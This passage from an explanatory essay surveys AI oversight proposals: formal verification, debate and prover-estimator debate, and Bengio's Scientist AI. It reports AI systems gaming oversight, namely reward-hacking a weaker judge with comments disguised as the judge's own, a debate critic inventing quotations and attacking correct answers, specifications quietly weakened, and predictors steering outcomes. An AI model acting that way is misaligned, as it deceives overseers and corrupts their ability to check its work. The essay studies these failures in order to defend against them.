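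The proof covers everything people could do below the speed limit, so nobody has to predict where they will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, as a set of possibilities that the verifier must consider in full. But the proof would not apply to someone running at 5 metres per second, who could collide with the robot. A more cautious model would allow for runners, but the robot would then have to stop more often. For the persuasive essay, a model that allowed every possible reaction would include harmful ones, so no proof could show that the essay was safe.

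Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society already expects more than tests from dangerous technology. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are good evidence of its safety only while conditions stay similar, and other drivers might start to behave differently around such cars.

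One objection is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies, one of which is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, then an *n*-step plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in ten thousand, this bound is about 90 percent for 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. People would also need good evidence for the value of *ε*, which the proof does not provide.

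They also argue that an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people cannot read or audit. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage. In the robot example, anyone can see the assumption about walking speed and object to it.

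### Proving the wrong statement

The main objection to relying on proofs is that a proof shows only that an output meets the specification, and the specification may not express what people wanted. This can happen even with a task as simple as sorting numbers from smallest to largest. The table lists specifications that someone might write, each adding a condition to the one before, along with a wrong output that each accepts for the list 5, 2, 9.

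| The output must… | Wrong output that it accepts |
|---|---|
| never go down from one number to the next | an empty list |
| also be as long as the input | 1, 2, 3 |
| also contain only numbers from the input | 2, 2, 2 |
| also contain each number as often as the input does | none |

A program that always returns an empty list provably meets the first specification, so a proof checker would accept it. If an AI system writes the specification, the program and the proof, it can make its task easier by leaving a condition out of the specification, whether or not it is trying to deceive anyone.

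People can look for such omissions by testing the specification on outputs they already know to be right or wrong, which is similar to mutation testing. They can also check whether the specification accepts more than one output for the same input. The first three specifications each accept at least two outputs for the same list, which shows that something is missing. But a specification that accepts only one output for each input can still be wrong, like the short rule for leap years.

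A specification for the strawberry plan would be far harder to write. It might start by requiring every molecule in the copy to be within some distance of its position in the original. A plan that poisons the laboratory could still meet this condition. Requiring that nothing else in the laboratory change would rule out every plan, because any machine gives off some heat. So people would have to list which changes are acceptable, including changes nobody would think of until a machine caused them. They would also need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that even a perfect model of physics is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because this also depends on facts about human cells.

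Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. They suggest starting with narrow ones, such as rules of the road for a self-driving car, or a limit on how harmful the molecules from an automated medical laboratory may be. It may also be possible to replace a vague idea such as harm with something easier to define, such as the distance in the robot example. They also suggest checking an output against several specifications at once, so that a mistake in one does less damage. AI systems could also build large specifications from small parts, and people would then check each part.

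These measures probably work best when the specification is much simpler than the output. People can understand the rule about the robot's distance without understanding how its software recognises a person. For the strawberry plan, a complete specification might be about as hard to check as the plan itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, are more sceptical and call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". In their engineering tradition, the most critical systems are expected to fail fewer than once in a billion uses. They think meeting this standard requires engineers to understand a system's workings almost completely, which is not currently feasible with machine learning. They also point out that many serious accidents happen when every component meets its requirements, because the components interact in unexpected ways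 or the requirements are faulty. Their examples include the Boeing 737 crashes linked to MCAS, the aircraft's automatic flight-control software.

Bloomfield and Rushby would instead surround an AI system with simpler guards that step in when it does something dangerous. Engineers can verify these guards by conventional methods, so there is less to prove. However, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards, too, need well-defined safety requirements to detect danger, and that some will need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A guard could stop the robot from hitting someone, but it is much less clear what kind of guard could detect a misleading report about a strawberry plan.

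Dalrymple and colleagues point out that to prove a system never lies, a verifier would need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs. Writing honesty into the specification therefore does not avoid the unsolved problem that Christiano and colleagues illustrated with the diamond.

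## The view that the range of checkable questions can be extended

A proof helps only where people can state exactly what they want. For other questions, some researchers hope to extend the testable range. People would start with AI assistance they can check directly, use it to check harder answers, and then use those answers to check still harder ones.

### Building up from what people can check

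The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this approach in general terms in his essays on solving the alignment problem. He thinks the central difficulty is that AI systems must behave well on "dangerous inputs", which give them a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can test this directly, because a failed test could cause one. Even on safe inputs, a system's behaviour may be too complicated for people to judge.

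People can trust an output because they have examined it or because they trust the process that produced it. Anyone can confirm that 8,633 is 89 × 97 by multiplying, whoever found the factors. Patients can rarely check a blood test themselves, but they may trust it because the laboratory has a good record. People usually rely on both kinds of trust.

The outputs of advanced AI systems are harder to check. A system might fake data, tamper with measuring instruments, or work too quickly for anyone to follow. People then have to rely more on what they know about how the output was produced, or on a second system's assessment of it. They need separate reasons to trust the second system, since it would be little help if it made the same mistakes as the first.

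He proposes building trust in stages. Once people have good reason to trust one system's work, they can use it to evaluate the next system's. He suspects that with such help, people could recognise a solar cell or a cancer cure that works and is not catastrophically harmful. They would still need to know something about the process to rule out faked evidence, and even with good assistance they may be unable to assess work in some fields. Each added stage also creates another chance for a mistake.

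### Debate

Debate is the most developed method of this kind. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, two systems advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. The judge may prefer Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob can reply that an express passport service takes only two weeks. Each system has an incentive to raise the point its opponent is least able to answer, so the judge does not have to think of the passport or hear every argument about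 both places.

Debate might make some dangerous outputs safer to judge. If an answer is very long, the systems can show the judge small parts of it, so one system could warn about a harmful answer from the other while most of it stays hidden. This would help with a plan that contains one dangerous step, but less with a persuasive essay, whose effect may depend on the whole text.

To show how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a simple program *H* that can do only a limited amount of computation. Without help, *H* can answer only easy questions. If one AI system helps, *H* can also answer questions whose evidence is easy to check, such as whether a large number has a factor in a certain range. With two systems, *H* can judge a whole exchange of statements *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on about a question *q*. For suitable questions, people can choose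 *H* so that the answer is yes exactly when

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until *H* accepts. Their Theorem 1 shows that this works for every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an impossibly long time. Similarly, a Go novice who cannot tell whether a professional's move is good can still see who won the game.

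### Narrowing a calculation to one line

Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. Bob can expose the error by making her split her count repeatedly, a method that Irving and colleagues describe. At each stage, Alice gives a count for each half of the range, and Bob chooses the half whose count he says is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
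|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 1 in 49–56, 3 in 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 57–60, 1 in 61–64 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 57–58, 1 in 59–60 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 | 57 is prime, 58 is not |

Alice's two counts must add up to her previous one, so at least one of them is always wrong. After six splits, she has to defend the claim that 57 is prime. The judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and rules for Bob. The judge has checked six additions and one number instead of all 64 numbers. For a range of a trillion numbers, 40 splits would be enough. If Alice had given the right count of 18 and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no wrong count to challenge.

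In a faster version, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the calculation consists of *m* simple logical steps, each with two inputs, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. For about a million steps, the limit is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob chose, two give its inputs and one gives its result. The paper also proves that for every question debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

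These results assume that both systems have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob can recount the primes in each half to find which count is wrong. But it may be much harder to find an error than to know that there is one.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about questions such as physics problems. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. One was to say something ambiguous and later adopt whichever meaning was more convenient. An AI debater's opponent could counter this by questioning a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. But Barnes and Christiano had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

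They illustrate this with a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both systems can determine this. Alice still claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors in two and claims that neither half contains one. Bob can tell that she is wrong about at least one half, but not which. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range and find a factor within about a thousand steps, but no published method can factor a number of this size in a practical time.

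Alice can also make the same accusation against Bob, insisting that his proof that the test is reliable must contain an error she cannot locate. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each system says the other's is flawed. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that factors are much harder to find than errors in a short proof. However, they could build dishonest arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they found no obvious way to tell these from honest ones.

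Random checks work only for some arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single wrong step makes its conclusion false. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5 percent chance of finding the error. But if at least 100 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, 50 checks would find an error in an argument for a false conclusion more than 99 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust debates only about arguments that are small enough or robust enough for random checking to work, and that many important decisions have no such argument.

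*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it is often impractical to avoid the problem by making an AI system write out everything in steps that people can follow. The system may reach an answer by a short calculation of its own, while the version that people could judge is too long for it to produce. Systems therefore need a way to explore only part of that version, which gives a dishonest system room to hide a flaw.

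### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then chooses the one where she thinks Bob's probability is most wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. If Bob gave it a probability *p*, Alice receives

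*s* × (*v* − *p*),

where *v* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and *s* is 1 if she said *p* was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Bob loses whatever she gains.

Suppose Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims, for each part, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, so he gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

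Alice can also earn a reward in earlier rounds if Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims do not fit the probability he gave the larger one. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover her earlier losses.

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice answers honestly and the argument meets two conditions, then on nearly all questions her average payoff is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. Here *d* is the number of levels in the argument and *ρ* measures how fragile it is. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff over all questions to at most

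Pr(Alice's answer is right)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

and this strategy does not need much more computation than hers. Bob can make *η* as small as he likes by computing more. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly on nearly all questions.

One condition is that the honest Alice can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up. The other is that her argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of turning out differently, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most *ρε*.

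For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most do. If two of the eight, chosen at random, turn out to be worthless, the remaining six are no longer a majority. Each of the eight had a one in four chance of being chosen, so *ρ* is 4. But if an argument fails whenever any one of its ten parts is wrong, *ρ* is 10, because a single error placed at random always makes the conclusion fail, while each part has only a one in ten chance of being wrong.

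This difference greatly affects training, because the number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows roughly like *ρ*ᵈ. An argument that splits into ten parts at each of six levels has a million lowest-level steps. If *ρ* is 4, the formula gives 4,096 debates, but if *ρ* is 10, it gives a million, which is no better than going through every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that systems could supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

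Without stability, an honest Alice may lose even though she is right, but Bob can still beat a dishonest one. The guarantee holds on average, not for each question, and it assumes that the judge is right about the claims that reach the last round. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three further authors found and corrected the mistake.

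### Experiments with human and AI judges

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but it was less reliable when everyone had the same information, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

One study involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological subjects that few non-experts know much about, such as mirror life. One copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debates and 57.6 percent afterwards. In a comparison called consultancy, a single system argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned it, and accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8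 percent after). When groups of judges cast weighted votes, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Debate clearly helped these people, but they would have been right half the time by guessing, and even the groups were wrong in more than a third of cases. The results for AI judges were less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the fall may be due to chance.

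Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which AI judges benefit from debate. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairs tested and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

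Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added no measurable gain. This supports having a second system look for mistakes, but it provides little evidence about the theorems, where the judge's advantage comes from narrowing an argument over many rounds.

Neither study trained its models to win these debates, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a weaker model that judged its solutions. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, for example by adding comments to its solutions that were made to look like the judge's own. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy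 fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's belief in the solution fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between those two results. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. This is especially valuable for questions without known answers, where nobody could tell when to stop training to avoid a decline.

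However, the critic did not learn to be honest. In preliminary runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited their length. It learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, sometimes by quibbling about the wording of the problem. With a weaker judge, it often invented quotations. Letting the first system reply in an extra round made this judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and methods, training with debate will produce systems that exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

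### What debate does not reach

The theorems describe what happens when both systems play well, but training may stop before they do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out what would have to be true for debate to make a system safe. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, its argument assumes, among other things, that training converges and explores enough strategies. Prover-estimator debate relies on the same assumptions. In theory, people can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, but only if Bob has also learned to play well, because a dishonest Alice might score highly against a poor estimator.

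Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models for prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts. The systems exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour instead of learning truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, but their models were very small, starting with Llama-3.2-1B, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. The experiment shows that good incentives are not enough, but it is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

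Even successful training would let people check only some of the questions they cannot check now. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, after which people could use a system's answers without a debate. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about evaluation simulators still applies to questions where debate would not have produced reliable marks, because a system might have learned to give the answers that win debates. People could instead hold a debate about every important answer, but this protects them only where the judge can settle the dispute. Carlsmith also treats good behaviour on safe inputs as only one step. People would still need evidence that a system was not pretending, and that it would behave the same way when it had a real chance to do harm.

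For some questions, a judge cannot assess any step of the argument. Irving and colleagues give the example of debating whether a coin landed heads, which is useless if the judge is never shown the coin. A similar problem arises when a system knows something from experience rather than reasoning. A model trained on millions of examples might accurately predict how readers will react to an essay without any chain of small claims that leads to the prediction. Barnes and Christiano point out that human experts, too, can often be 90 percent confident of an answer for good reasons, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. For such knowledge, Barnes and Christiano think people may have to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from its data, instead of verifying each answer through debate.

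## The view that honesty should come from how a predictor is trained

If people cannot check a model's individual answers, they need a reason to trust how it was trained. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who helped found modern deep learning, thinks the right kind of training can provide that reason. He proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. He told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about AI safety had risen "by a big margin" over the past year.

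Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compares such a predictor to a very good simulator of the laws of physics, which predicts what will happen without preferring any outcome. He argues that today's language models pick up goals nobody chose because they first learn to imitate people and then learn to give answers that people reward. The most detailed case for a predictor without such goals is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

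### Separating facts from claims

A model trained to continue text learns to predict what people would write, including their mistakes and lies. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the training text so that every record in it is true. They would state measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs as facts, and record everything else as something that somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025. Claims in scientific papers would also be recorded as statements, so the predictor does not have to treat the current consensus as fact.

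Bengio earlier called this step "truthification", and the paper calls it epistemic contextualisation. The step also lets people ask either how likely somebody is to write a sentence or how likely the sentence is to be true. Bengio argues that ordinary language models only really answer the first kind of question.

### One sentence from start to finish

Suppose an engineer who works for the owner of a bridge writes, "The bridge is safe." Software turns this into a record: "In a report of 3 May 2025, an engineer employed by the owner wrote that the bridge is safe."

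A component called the Explainer then proposes statements that might account for the record. One of them must be the claim in factual form, "The bridge is safe." Another might be that the owner wants to avoid paying for repairs. Nobody has observed whether these statements are true, so the predictor gives each a probability.

To use invented numbers, suppose the predictor starts with a 90 percent probability that the bridge is safe. It also estimates that the owner's engineers call 95 percent of safe bridges safe, and 60 percent of unsafe ones. The probability of the record is then

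0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915.

Training adjusts the predictor so that its explanations fit the records better. Different explanations can fit a single record equally well. For example, if only half of such bridges were safe, and engineers approved 95 percent of the safe ones and 88 percent of the rest, the answer would also be 0.915. To learn how these engineers behave, the predictor needs other records, such as collapses of bridges they had approved.

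The engineer's report raises the probability that the bridge is safe from 90 to about 93 percent. Now suppose a record in factual form gives the size of a crack, and cracks of that size occur in 2 percent of safe bridges and 60 percent of unsafe ones. The probability becomes

(0.9 × 0.95 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.32.

The answer to whether the bridge is safe should therefore be 32 percent. The answer to whether another of the owner's engineers would call it safe should be about 71 percent, assuming that engineer's verdict depends only on the state of the bridge. The rewriting is meant to keep these two questions separate.

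The ideal answer to any question is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after taking all the data into account:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is any context the questioner adds, and *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records. *P*₀ is the set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data, which favour short descriptions of how the world works. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a large dataset, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

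### Statements that nobody has checked

Most of the statements people care about never appear in the data in factual form, but Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to handle them for three reasons. First, the Explainer must include the claim itself, so the predictor is trained on the factual form for every subject that people make claims about. Second, one fact can explain many records. If the bridge is safe, that helps explain the engineer's report, the load test results and the lack of accidents, so a predictor that uses this fact can describe the data more briefly than one that treats each record separately. Third, new sentences consist of familiar words, so the predictor should be able to interpret sentences that were not in its training data.

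However, the factual form could acquire the wrong meaning. If no inspection can reveal corrosion inside a bridge's cables, the predictor might, like the evaluation simulator, treat "The bridge is safe" as if it meant "A careful inspector would call the bridge safe". It would still predict every inspection report as well as a predictor that used the correct meaning.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a sentence's meaning has to fit its paraphrases and translations, related measurements, and whatever follows from it, such as the claim that the cables can carry 40 tonnes. A different hidden meaning would make the predictor's account of the world longer, so it would have to improve the predictions enough to make up for the added length. They present this as an assumption that people should test. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning and said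 he could not completely rule it out.

### Ignoring the effects of predictions

A predictor might also mislead people to change what happens. If developers scored it on how well its forecasts turned out after release, it could score higher by giving biased answers that led people to provide it with more computing power.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. Nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether real or only predicted. This also applies when developers choose between saved versions of the network. They train the network on a fixed dataset, and can add later events only as ordinary records for a new training run.

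The predictor must still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. For example, people can ask it what would happen if it published a forecast of 70 percent. But training does not adjust the forecast based on those effects.

Bengio and colleagues make the idea exact by considering swaps between possible futures that were equally likely beforehand, while leaving the past unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat the swapped futures alike. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line at each turn. If the predictor publishes a probability between 25 and 75 percent for a step to the right, this becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with the goal of moving the marker to 3 could forecast 75 percent whenever the marker is below 3 and 25 percent whenever it is above.

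Left and right were equally likely beforehand, so a consequence-invariant predictor *Q* must satisfy

*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*)

at every position *z*. If it forecasts 75 percent at position 2, it must forecast 25 percent at −2, which pushes the marker away from 3. The condition therefore rules out steering towards 3 from both sides. It does not rule out steering towards 0, because that strategy treats left and right alike.

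The posterior always satisfies this condition, but a newly initialised network almost certainly does not. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only that the training process treat swapped futures alike. They acknowledge that this would be hard to confirm from the system's behaviour.

If training works this way, it doesn't reward a predictor for manipulating people. But a predictor can report inspectors' opinions as facts without having any goal, and ignoring consequences doesn't correct this. The swaps leave the past unchanged, so the condition also doesn't constrain the predictor's answers about existing corrosion.

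### What the paper proves

Some of the paper's results describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. They assume that at least one of the causal models the predictor can consider is correct and that the data reveal enough about it. Most importantly, they assume that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask.

Bengio and colleagues use this assumption to prove, in Proposition 4.14, that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare. A predictor is unjustifiably confident if, for example, it gives a statement a probability above 95 percent when the posterior probability is below 90 percent. That is an error of more than five percentage points, and convergence already makes such errors rare, so the proposition adds little to the assumption. The predictor could still be overconfident on unusual questions.

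They also consider using the predictor as a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would increase the odds of a specified harm too much. As the predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. People must separately show that a system using the posterior is safe enough, because small increases in risk can compound. If each of 100 answers multiplied the odds of harm by 1.09, a risk of one in a million would grow to about 1 in 180.

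Theorem 5.26 applies to real networks at any stage of training, including ones that are still far from the posterior. It states that

Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would increase the risk of the specified harm by more than its designers allow. If randomly initialised networks were sorted into groups with similar training scores, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion, but if *C* is a trillion, the limit rises to 100% and the theorem gives no protection.

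Bengio and colleagues assume that *C* is limited and argue that it should be small, because training contains no signal that points towards harm. With this assumption, the proof takes only a few lines. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. The theorem concerns harm, so a predictor that gives false answers without causing the specified harm does not count as dangerous.

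The paper reports no experiments. It suggests asking pairs of questions that differ only in whether they use the factual form, and searching for dangerous networks among those with similar scores. In an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio about an early prototype. Bengio said that the plan was to build one, but that the mathematics would probably not apply to it because it would not meet all the conditions.

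### How rare dangerous predictors are

Bengio expects *R* to be small because achieving a difficult goal takes many correct choices. He illustrates this with Go. If only 1 percent of the available moves are good at each turn, and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, the chance of winning with random moves is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Predictors that reliably bring about a harmful outcome should be similarly rare among all possible predictors.

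The paper applies this to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gradually harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 responses to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Rarity alone is not enough, because training is supposed to find accurate predictors, which are also extremely rare among random networks. Bengio and colleagues answer that training rewards accuracy but not harm, and that they compare only networks with similar scores.

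A more serious problem is that mistakes often share a cause. If a predictor treated "An inspector would call this safe" as meaning "This is safe", it could misjudge every danger that inspectors miss. If 1 in 1,000 networks with good scores had learned to do this, close to 1 in 1,000 could make thousands of related mistakes. Bengio and colleagues stress that their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the harmful errors hardly affected the training score. They expect a systematic misreading to conflict with other evidence and lower the score, but this has to be true of the particular misreadings that would cause harm.

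The argument is also about harms that a single mistake would probably not cause. But for a plan like the one for copying a strawberry, a single wrong answer about safety might be enough to cause harm.

### Withholding answers without lying

Bengio accepts that Scientist AI would not completely solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He imagines using the predictor to sort statements into true, false and unknown, depending on whether their probability is close to 1, close to 0 or in between. A very capable predictor might work out things that people could not, but still answer "unknown" because its training examples included only conclusions that people could reach. Bengio argues that this is the worst that can happen, and that people can trust the predictor when it answers "true" or "false".

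This would be enough for a cautious guardrail, which can block an action unless the predictor is confident that the risk is low. Future harm is usually uncertain, so people would ask how likely it is. A statement such as "The probability of harm is between 1 and 2 percent" is either true or false of the posterior, even if nobody knows whether the harm will occur.

But a predictor that answered "unknown" to everything would be useless even though it never lied, so people would also need to measure how often it answers confidently. Bengio's assurance about confident answers holds only as the predictor approaches the posterior, so an evaluation simulator could still be confident and wrong about the corroded bridge.

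This standard of honesty also differs from that of Friedl and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues compare the answers with the posterior instead of with the system's own beliefs, and do not count knowledge hidden inside the network as a failure.

### Agents, cost and time

Companies mostly want AI systems that act, and it would be easy to turn a predictor into one by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. If the predictor instead serves as a guardrail for a separately trained agent, the agent might find actions whose risks the predictor underestimates. In the interview, Bengio suggested training the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that the agent does not learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. He said he had only recently started working on this, and the 2026 paper does not cover agents built on the predictor.

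Wiblin also suggested that using Scientist AI to monitor an existing agent might double the computing power required, and Bengio agreed that this was roughly right. He thinks a guardrail could use less, since it only has to predict harm. A competitive agent would need about as much computing power as the best existing models, which LawZero cannot afford.

The programme might also come too late to influence how companies build advanced AI. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches, and that even an early guardrail could buy time. His reply is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't make the method more likely to work.

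### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

Friedl and colleagues write that their results "likewise apply" to systems like Scientist AI. They make this claim in one sentence, citing an earlier description of the design without examining its parts. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss the theorem, although Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both papers.

The rewriting addresses one of Friedl and colleagues' results, the one about predictable mistakes. In the example of the timing fault that an engineer overlooks 70 percent of the time, the data would now record that the engineer approved the program, which is true. A predictor can then give approval a probability of 70 percent and correctness a probability near zero. This works only if the factual records contain no predictable mistakes. If the people who prepare the data record a common misconception as a fact, the predictor will learn to repeat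 it.

The impossibility theorem covers training without any mistakes, and the rewriting does not remove its premises, because the records still contain only what people were able to observe. Reporting probabilities does not solve the problem either. Friedl and colleagues note that under some scoring rules forecasters do best by reporting their real probabilities, but these rules need the true outcome, which nobody has for an unchecked statement. An evaluation simulator could report the probability that its evaluator would accept an answer.

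Scientist AI must break the premise of indifference, so its training has to favour an honest predictor over an evaluation simulator even when both fit the records equally well. It does in the paper's mathematics, because Bengio and colleagues require that only the posterior gets a perfect score. The posterior gives one answer to every question, checked or not, so a simulator that gave different answers would score worse. But this is a condition they place on the training. Developers cannot calculate the posterior to compare a network with it, so they would have to rely on how well the network's answers fit the records and each other. The posterior must also give the factual form its intended meaning.

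How far training can meet this condition probably depends on the question. An engineer might approve the function that fails on a list of 1.5 billion names, but the size of the list and the computer's limit on whole numbers together imply that it can fail. If the data include these facts in factual form, and training penalises contradictory answers, a predictor that calls the function correct should lose points. But if no record depends on whether there is corrosion inside the cables, the honest predictor and the simulator fit the data equally well, and training can favour the honest one only if its account of the world is simpler.

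## Whether short, fast and general programs are more likely to be honest

Several of these proposals depend on the honest program being simpler than the dishonest one. Barstad relies on this for programs that AI systems write, and Bengio and colleagues for a predictor's account of the world. However, Christiano and colleagues describe situations in which the dishonest program is simpler.

Suppose people keep only the programs that answer every scored question correctly, and then choose the one with the lowest penalty *C*. The penalty might measure a program's length, its computing time or a mixture of the two. As with the scores discussed earlier, they will end up with an honest program if

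lowest *C* of any honest program that passes < lowest *C* of any dishonest program that passes.

Very simple programs have no beliefs to report, so for them "honest" can only mean right on every input.

The inequality holds for the area of a square, because program B is the formula `s*s` plus a condition. It fails for leap years, because "divisible by four" is the right rule with part of it missing. A penalty on length therefore discourages programs that add exceptions to the right rule, but favors programs that leave part of the rule out.

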